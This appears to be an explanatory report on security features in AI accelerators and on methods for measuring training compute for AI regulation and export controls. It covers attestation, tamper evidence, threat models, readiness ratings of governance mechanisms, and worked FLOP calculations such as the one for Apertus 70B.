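# Security features in AI accelerators and the precise measurement of computing power for AI governance

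## AI accelerators, computing power and the reasons for measuring it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic behind large AI models. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers train their largest models on thousands of these chips at once. The total number of operations used to train a model, its training compute, is a rough early indicator of what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers have therefore written training-compute thresholds into law, and export-control officials restrict who may buy the fastest chips.

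Both kinds of rule depend on facts that outsiders cannot easily see: how many operations a set of chips performed, for which model, and where the chips are. Researchers have proposed features that would let the hardware produce evidence of these facts that would convince someone who does not trust its owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Their definition covers network cards and switches as well as accelerators. It also includes software-only changes, because many chips already contain security functions that new firmware could use.

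### The chip and its surroundings

An accelerator contains thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply numbers and add up the products. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Running the network mostly means multiplying large grids of weights by grids of data. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation.

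The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. A single accelerator has too little of this memory for the largest models. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has 80 gigabytes in its most common version, while a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each needs a terabyte. Developers therefore split a large model across many accelerators, which must exchange partial results as they compute. NVIDIA's NVLink provides fast links between the accelerators within a server or rack, and network cards and switches connect the racks into a cluster. Fast links also distinguish data-centre chips from gaming hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) excludes consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 from his monitoring scheme and identifies them by their lower bandwidth between chips.

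Every accelerator also needs a host, the server's ordinary processor, which runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerator over a connection called PCIe. Firmware, the low-level software on the accelerator, starts the device and manages its clock speed, power and memory. The server's owner can replace any program on the host, so a figure reported by a host program is only as trustworthy as the owner. Firmware is harder to alter than host software, and circuits in the silicon are harder still.

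### Operations, speed and scale

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, could finish in about 0.14 milliseconds. Real workloads run slower than the peak because the arithmetic units sometimes sit idle until data arrives. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is called its utilisation.

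The table below gives a sense of scale, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation. The power figures are based on the 10.2 kilowatts that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives for a server with eight H100s, and they leave out cooling, storage and the wider network. The last column uses 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

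| Hardware | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Power | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10^15 | 1.3 kW | about 790 years |
| Server with 8 chips | 8 × 10^15 | 10.2 kW | about 99 years |
| Cluster of 20,000 chips | 2 × 10^19 | 25.5 MW | about 14 days |
| Cluster of 100,000 chips | 10^20 | 128 MW | about 3 days |

On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is a realistic order of magnitude for a large training run, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses. They also report that the compute used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade, so any fixed number of FLOP soon falls below the frontier.

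Training produces a model's weights. The cluster processes a batch of data, computes how wrong the model's output was, adjusts the weights and repeats the cycle for weeks or months, with all the chips communicating closely. Inference is the use of the finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, and separate copies exchange little data, so inference can be spread across hardware in different places. Across all users, though, inference takes more computing power than training. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90 percent of its workload. Those figures predate the chatbot boom, but they illustrate why a large total on a chip's counter is not enough to distinguish a training run from months of answering customers.

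### Why regulators look at computing power

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware relies on three properties of computing power. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Large AI clusters can be detected because of their size. A cluster draws tens of megawatts, needs cooling equipment and a grid connection on the same scale, and fills a building that can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also doesn't show what is running inside it.

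Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, and that two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm for free once it is published, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Computing hardware can be quantified because anyone with access to it can count the chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas researchers' talent has no agreed unit.

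A concentrated supply chain makes all of this more practical. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, NVIDIA designed more than 90 percent of data-centre GPUs, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If a handful of companies adopted a security feature, nearly every advanced accelerator would have it. This would affect few other products, since O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure of less than 0.00025 percent for data-centre AI chips' share of all chips produced in 2023. However, the concentration may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the mechanisms most useful for treaties could take about as long to develop and deploy as the concentration lasts.

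Measuring compute matters because it is related to what models can do. Scaling laws describe the observed pattern that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more compute, data and weights. Particular skills follow this pattern less closely and can appear abruptly. A model trained with little compute can still be dangerous, because a narrow model for a military task may not need much, and better algorithms steadily reduce the amount that a given capability requires. Compute is therefore best understood as a filter for deciding which projects deserve a closer look.

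A dangerous AI project is hardest to hide during training. Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to police the use of finished models as well, but consider this insufficient for the most severe risks. Thieves can steal a model's weights, anyone can copy them once they are public, and a copy runs on too little hardware for an inspector to notice.

Quantifiability is the weak point, because training compute is harder to measure than capacity. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is broadly fair for capacity, meaning the number of chips and their speed. Training compute is the part of that capacity used to train one model, often over months and across thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that methods for measuring it are not fully standardised. Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United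 States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking that a total was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

Export controls suffer from a similar lack of information. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip after it leaves the country. When a government cannot tell foreign users apart, it tends to restrict them all.

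### Keys, signatures and tampering

Ansari, citing a study by the research institute RAND, notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. But NVIDIA built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a regulator who receives a total from one cannot know whether somebody changed it on the way. Three cryptographic tools help with this problem.

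A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The hash of a firmware file can therefore be used to identify it.

A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since.

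Attestation combines these tools. A device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and a remote party checks it. NVIDIA does this in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. A program on the host collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them with credentials that trace back to NVIDIA's root of trust, the small protected part of a system on which its other security claims depend. The program sends the signed measurements to an NVIDIA server, which compares them with reference values for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail. In computer security, a "measurement" usually means a hash of software or settings, so a chip can pass this check without anyone learning how many operations it has performed.

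Commercial products have used security features for years. They stop iPhones from installing unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) lists AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA among the companies whose chips have many of the functions that governance would require. However, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, sold as a security device, contained a back door for government officials, so chip buyers have reason to ask whether a new mechanism would contain one too.

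Governance also has to treat the hardware's owner as a possible attacker. A company that buys a secure server normally wants its protections to work, but one that is hiding a training run wants them to fail, and it has the machine in its own building, with as much time and equipment as its budget allows. If its engineers extract the private key from a chip, they can sign any total they like, and the forgery will pass every check. Security engineers call this kind of falsification spoofing, and call physical interference with a device tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows lasting traces after someone opens it, which is useful if an inspector will examine it. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases its keys or disables the chip when opened. CNAS cautions that commercial chips generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

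### From proposal to first deployments

Shavit published the first detailed design in 2023. In his scheme, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer (the "prover") keeps a record of each training run. An inspector (the "verifier") examines a random sample of chips and checks that the snapshots match the declared runs. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. According to CNAS, when the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that it could exempt such products from the controls. CNAS and RAND published reports in 2024. CNAS proposed a security module that would block a chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a valid licence where the rules required one. It estimated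 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the module.

In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues described a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It adds a separate guarantee processor to the accelerator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, opened a grant round for the idea the same year. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) began a three-part report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to compromise on security.

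NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service, and said in its announcement that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. On 30 November 2026 the company said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, this covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100. Counting operations in a way that an owner cannot falsify is much further off. In April 2026 Ansari classed it as technically plausible but said it had no working prototype.

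## Deciding what must be proved, and against whom

Nobody can judge a counter or a security feature without knowing what it has to prove and who might try to defeat it. A counter that satisfies a regulator with the right to send inspectors may be useless to one without that right. The first task is therefore to write a requirement that states the claim to be proved, the chips and period the claim covers, and the attacker the counter or feature has to withstand.

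### Claims about the past and guarantees about the future

Ansari sorts hardware governance tools by purpose. Monitoring shows what people are using computing power for, as when a cloud company's billing records reveal that a customer has run thousands of chips for months. Verification lets an outsider confirm a claim, ideally without seeing the model or its data. Enforcement prevents a breach or punishes it, for example by closing a customer's account. These categories overlap, since Ansari lists on-chip operation counting under monitoring, but the same count reappears under verification when a guarantee processor certifies it to an outside party.

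Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also distinguish claims about what accelerators have done from guarantees about what they will do. A record that the owner cannot secretly alter is enough to support a claim about the past, such as "We trained this model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP." A guarantee such as "These chips will not take part in a larger run for the next five years" is credible only if the device can refuse work, even after the owner has changed its mind and opened the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne therefore accept a tamper-evident enclosure for claims about the past but want a tamper-responsive one for guarantees.

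The scope of a claim matters as much as time. A developer can support a claim about one training run with records from the chips that performed it. To show that it did no other large training runs, it has to account for the working time of every chip it has declared, and the verifier needs a separate reason to believe that it owns no others.

### What attackers can do, and whether they fear detection

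Ansari divides attackers into three levels according to their means:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, and mostly attack the logic of a system. They may change firmware where the start-up checks are weak, rearrange a workload so that a classifier mistakes it for something else, or exploit an error in the code that validates licences. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
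- Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive countries can also attack selected chips physically. With commercially available tools they can measure a chip's power use while it computes a signature and work out the secret key, or disturb its supply voltage for an instant to corrupt a licence check.
- Nation states have laboratories where engineers can open a chip, place probes on its wiring and alter its circuits with a focused beam of ions.

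Laboratory attacks are hard to scale because even a state could hardly edit thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging can affect an entire production run.

A description of an adversary should cover its willingness to be caught as well as its means. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Petrie and Aarne separate covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who do not care whether they are detected. They class AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. Such a company would tell only a few trusted employees about the cheating, for fear of whistleblowers, and would alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost. It would also favour firmware flaws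 that look like accidents. Even so, a conspiracy can grow fairly large. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in modifying its cars to pass emissions tests.

An attacker's skill and resources do not determine how much it cares about being caught. A state with an excellent laboratory may be anxious to avoid it while it belongs to a treaty, and a smuggler with modest skill may not care once the chips are out of the authorities' reach.

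### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026 and related engineering research, collected the hardware-level proposals and merged those that overlapped. This produced 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from concept (1) to proven product (9). Each rating reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of the mechanism. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

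| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software-based location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip operation counting, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
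| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to implementation | Training runs that start only after several parties have signed |

Some mechanisms have more than one rating because their versions differ in maturity. For example, reporting training compute to a regulator is deployable now, while a licence that the hardware enforces requires R&D.

Ansari next matches the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can do much of their work with tools that exist or nearly exist. Ansari names six core mechanisms for a treaty, four of which (operation counting, proof of training, FlexHEG claims and off-switches) still require R&D. Ansari therefore concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

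That conclusion is sound for measurement and enforcement on the chip, but too broad for treaties, because the other two core mechanisms are physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable today, and supply-chain controls, some of which are already in force. The ratings are also one author's judgement rather than the result of a formal survey of experts, and Ansari acknowledges that classified or proprietary work may be further ahead. They also go out of date quickly: Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term in April 2026, and by the end of November NVIDIA had announced that it would require location verification from some of its overseas customers.

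### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups and makes cheating by states detectable. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor and relies instead on the likelihood that a state diverting material will leave evidence.

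A calculation shows why this can work for chips. If a fraction f of an owner's chips has been altered and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips alters 1,000 of them. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation, those 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who examined 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. With 100 altered chips, the chance falls to 26 percent, but the same computation would take almost eight years.

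The result holds only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine and the owner cannot remove altered chips from the sample by reporting them as lost. If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine, the 95 percent drops to 78. Sampling also gives little protection against a back door built into every chip, because the sample contains no unaltered chip for comparison.

Finding the evidence in time is a harder problem. If the owner altered 10,000 chips, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so an annual inspection might come long after the run had finished. A penalty may still be justified, but by then it would be too late to recall copies of the model.

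Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for claims about the past, as long as the adversary fears exposure and inspectors can visit often enough, but it does nothing to stop an adversary who tampers openly. CNAS also considers tamper evidence potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible.

### The FlexHEG design goals

Petrie and Aarne have written the most detailed requirement so far. They list 25 goals for a full FlexHEG system, in six groups.

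| Group | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Guarantees | Run general-purpose logic, see workload data, keep accurate time, control the accelerator and check rules automatically |
| Security | Protect against non-invasive attacks, resist invasive ones, and keep communications and stored data confidential |
| Updates | Accept new rules only when enough of the designated parties have approved them |
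| Trust | Contain no back doors or deliberate flaws, and allow third parties to verify this |
| Burden | Add little cost, power use or network delay, fit existing racks and cooling, rarely raise false alarms, and leave reliability and developers' routines largely unaffected |
| Deployment | Be ready for large-scale use by 2027, work with different accelerators and allow installation at short notice |

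In a footnote they offer a "rough guess" at how much extra cost would be tolerable: 1 to 2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent if regulation requires the system, and 20 percent with high-level support. For a data centre costing $10 billion, that means $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion respectively. These figures estimate what buyers might accept, not what the hardware would cost. They show that political backing changes the engineering problem, since a design too expensive for voluntary use might be affordable under a treaty.

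Some of the goals conflict. A tamper-responsive enclosure improves security but makes repairs harder, and data-centre hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Either technicians must be able to make repairs without giving an attacker the same access, or the cluster must keep working with some of its chips out of service.

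The deadline is 2027 because large data centres are planned for 2025 to 2030, and their hardware may remain in use for years. As of December 2026, tamper-resistant counting existed only as designs and small experiments.

### Open questions and a case for restraint

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper covers four mechanisms: verifiable training and inference, verifiable cluster configuration, location verification and offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. They leave basic questions open. Engineers still need defences against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states. Nobody has settled how to protect chip owners' data and trade secrets, or how one mechanism could suit many chip designs and network layouts. Cost, disruption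 to operations and lead time also need investigation.

Lennart Heim, a compute-governance researcher, has argued for tempering enthusiasm for on-chip mechanisms. Ansari's account of several papers Heim co-wrote supports that caution. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim and other co-authors judged that cloud providers could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, although they expected confidential computing to come closer to allowing this. With Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, he warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of compute could entrench existing inequalities of power.

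O'Gara and colleagues argue against waiting because hardware takes years to reach the market. They say researchers should develop tools now that governments can later choose whether to use. This is compatible with Heim's caution as long as legislators do not assume the tools are already finished. Ansari likewise advises governments to fund research on immature mechanisms but not to pass laws that presuppose them. O'Gara and colleagues also concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing export controls because of it.

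### Three requirements

An export-control office wants to know whether chips sold abroad are still where the licence says they should be, and it does not need a FLOP count for that. Its adversary is a smuggling network or a complicit buyer, who fears detection only until the chips have crossed the border. Inspectors are unlikely to see the chips after that, so tamper evidence has little value. But if a chip stops responding, the office has a reason to investigate the buyer before approving another order. The intervals below are illustrative.

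> Each licensed chip must prove its identity and its presence in the licensed country at least once a week. The office will investigate any chip that misses four consecutive checks. Faking the responses of 1,000 chips must cost more than smugglers could earn from the chips.

If the office also wanted diverted chips to stop working, it would need a guarantee that holds against an overt adversary, which is much harder to provide.

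A domestic regulator with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to deal with companies that may break the rules covertly, and can use inspections, company records and whistleblowers against them. It needs to count the computation a developer uses, but the count doesn't always have to be precise. If a developer reports 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be three times as high and still be below the threshold. If it reports 9 × 10^24, a true figure 12 percent higher would be above it. The regulator must also add up computation done in different places. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. The regulator must count unreleased models too, because a developer can use a large one to train a smaller one for sale.

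Developers must report the training compute of every model above 10^24 FLOP, released or not, and include work done at all providers. The reported total must be accurate enough to show whether it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Random inspections and company records must be able to expose falsification by a small group of employees.

Proof is hardest to provide when two rival states agree to limit training. Each must prove to an opponent with first-rate laboratories that none of its chips are being used for prohibited training. Petrie and Aarne doubt that both sides would trust any single organisation and give it deep access to their AI programmes, so they want an open design that outsiders can audit.

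Each state must account for the use of all its accelerators and show that none contributed to a run above the agreed limit. Both states must be able to examine the measuring device's design and test samples of the device. Tampering must leave traces that inspectors can find before the altered chips could complete a prohibited run. The evidence must not reveal models or training data.

Even this requirement leaves two gaps. A device cannot report on chips that a state never declared, so the states would also need chip registries, supply-chain records and intelligence. The requirement also does not bind a state that leaves the agreement. Hardware that enforced the limit automatically could still bind that state, but Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues thought fully automatic compliance checks on the device were unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation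 of sovereignty. Without such enforcement, a state that withdrew would keep its working chips, and its rival would get a warning at most.

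## Defining and calculating training compute

A developer with perfect records of a training run could still report several different totals for its compute. The developer could count the arithmetic operations that the model's mathematics requires or those that the chips performed. It could also include or leave out fine-tuning, failed experiments and the generation of training data. A regulator therefore has to define training compute before assessing how accurately a developer has measured it.

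### Algorithmic and executed operations

Algorithmic operations are the multiplications and additions needed to train a given model on a given amount of data. Anyone who knows the model's design can calculate their number on paper. Executed operations are those the chips perform, and they usually outnumber algorithmic operations.

One reason is recomputation. In training, a batch of data passes forward through the network and produces intermediate results called activations. The chips then work backwards through the network, using the activations to calculate how to adjust each weight. Storing all the activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard many of them and have the chips compute them again later. The forward pass makes up about a third of the arithmetic in training, so repeating all of it adds about a third to the executed count without changing the finished model.

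Padding also adds computation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software often adds dummy tokens to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. If texts average 3,000 tokens and the software pads them to 4,096, the chips do about 37 percent more work than the texts require.

Crashes also waste work. One example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on up to 4,096 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which combine an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. The software saved a copy of the weights every 250 training steps (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*). At 16.8 million tokens per step, a crash just before the next save would have wasted about 24 minutes of the full cluster's work, and the engineers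 expected a failure every few hours.

Low-precision arithmetic can also make the algorithmic count differ from the number of executed operations. An accelerator can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Switching to 8 bits leaves the algorithmic count unchanged, but the software has to rescale numbers to fit the narrower range, which adds executed operations. If a chip lacks a sufficiently precise format, software can also combine several less precise multiplications to produce one precise result. Some formats hold integers, so a count restricted to floating-point operations would miss operations in those formats.

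Developers mostly publish algorithmic counts, whereas a counter on the chip would record executed operations. Comparing the two requires knowing how much of the executed computation was recomputation, padding or lost work.

### Calculating from the model

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting a repeated token each time it is processed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

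The factor of 6 comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4 FLOP, because the chips must calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the activations.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, P must be the number of active parameters, meaning those that process any one token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, activates 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while using all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is 15 times too high. The higher figure is also well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

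The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. Attention multiplies activations by each other rather than by weights, so the compute it requires depends on the length of the text. The performance figures in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) use 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and omit attention, which accounted for about 2 percent of the total in that model's main training phase.

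### Calculating from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation over that time. Developers often report N × L in GPU-hours, which must be multiplied by 3,600 to get GPU-seconds. If the cluster changed size during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

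The peak speed that a manufacturer publishes is not always a true ceiling. In tests described in *LLMQ* (2025), NVIDIA's L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP/s in a large matrix multiplication, against an advertised 362 trillion, while the cheaper 5060 Ti reached 108 percent of its supposed peak. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, which is 56 percent of NVIDIA's figure of 989 trillion, or 70 percent of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook lists as achievable. Both percentages give the same total when multiplied by the speed they are based on, but multiplying the 70 percent by NVIDIA's peak would overstate the total by about a quarter.

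Utilisation varies much more. Beam's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, ran at 21 percent in steady operation and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1. With the 56 percent above, these figures span a threefold range, so an outsider who knows only the chips and the hours can badly misjudge the training compute.

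Using the developer's own utilisation figure solves this problem, but the hardware-based count is then usually not independent of the model-based one. Most developers publish model FLOPs utilisation, which is the number of algorithmic operations completed per second divided by peak speed. To calculate it, they first work out the operations per token from the model's design. Putting this figure into the hardware formula therefore gives back the model-based count, so agreement between the two confirms little.

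Developers already use this method to check their legal position. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP for a language model and concludes that the EU's rules on systemic risk do not apply. Pretraining took about 235,000 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips at 21 percent utilisation, or about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP at the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. The final stages took 4,000 GPU-hours and 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so their utilisation was about 8 percent. Assuming 21 percent for these stages too would have more than doubled their estimated compute, but they were too small here to affect the conclusion.

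### Apertus 70B by both methods

The short formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a program that counts the operations in each part of the network, and it gave 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent more. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. The program counts a comparison between every pair of tokens in a text, although in this type of model a token can only draw on earlier ones. Counting only the permitted pairs would reduce the total to about 6.5 × 10^24.

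The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours. In tests with 4,096 chips, each chip processed 723 tokens per second. At about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, each chip achieved 33 percent of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| Method | Inputs | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Detailed count | Every part of the network, texts of 4,096 tokens | 6.74 × 10^24 |
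| Hardware, utilisation from measured speed | 6 million GPU-hours at 33 percent | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, assumed utilisation | 6 million GPU-hours at 50 percent | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, peak speed only | 6 million GPU-hours at 100 percent | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The 4 percent gap between the second and third results is small enough to come from rounding in the GPU-hours. Slow periods may also have contributed, since 15 trillion tokens in 6 million GPU-hours is an average of 694 tokens per second per GPU rather than 723. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) traced early slowdowns to other users' traffic on shared storage, delayed network messages and faulty driver software.

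The fourth result matters more for regulation because the Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in its own hardware-based examples. Under that assumption, Apertus appears to exceed the EU's threshold, although its training compute is about a third below it.

The choice of hours can have the same effect. The 6 million GPU-hours leave out time spent loading weights, recovering from failures and fixing early performance problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours. At 33 percent utilisation, those hours would again put the total just above 10^25. But utilisation has to be averaged over the same period as the hours, and over the whole 90 days it is about 21 percent.

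The short formula also has a limit, which the Commission seems to have set in the wrong place. The Commission recommends the formula for dense models, in which every parameter processes every token, provided that the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, easily meets this condition for a text of 65,536 tokens, which it can handle. But counted as above, attention at that length would need more arithmetic than all the multiplications by weights, so the formula would capture less than half of the total. Comparing the length of the text with the width of the network's layers, which is 8,192 in Apertus, would reveal the problem.

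Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined both methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found that training compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and saw a need for standardised methods.

### Which work counts

Even a perfect count of one training run doesn't settle what else belongs in the total. There are three main sets of rules for this. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its principles in May 2024. Its *Issue Brief* aims to count the operations that make the final model more capable. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count all the compute a project uses, because developers would otherwise move work into exempt categories. The European Commission's guidelines fall between these two approaches. They do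 not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it uses an indicative level of 10^23 FLOP and counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether the model presents systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table uses the cumulative definition.

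| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | All count equally | No specific rule | All count equally |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Included | May be left out |
| Discarded branches and experiments | Excluded | Included | May be left out if only people learned from them |
| Synthetic training data | No specific rule | Included, unless others released it openly | Included if not publicly accessible, with rejected samples |
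| Training the teacher model in distillation | No specific rule | Included, unless others released it openly | May be left out |
| Fine-tuning for safety | No specific rule | May be left out if it adds no capability | Included |
| Permitted error | Approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent | Reasonable, documented estimates | 30 percent of the reported estimate |

The Forum's case for leaving out recomputation is strong. If recomputation counted, two developers could produce identical weights from identical data, yet the one with less memory would report up to a third more compute. Casper and colleagues regard the exclusion as a loophole, but the algorithmic count already includes each recomputed operation once.

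They have a better case for counting the compute spent on discarded versions of a model. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the best, the other nine helped to find it. The Commission accepts this reasoning for data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. For experiments, it exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. This exemption clearly covers a failed research project, but it is less clear whether it covers software that trains many versions and picks the best automatically.

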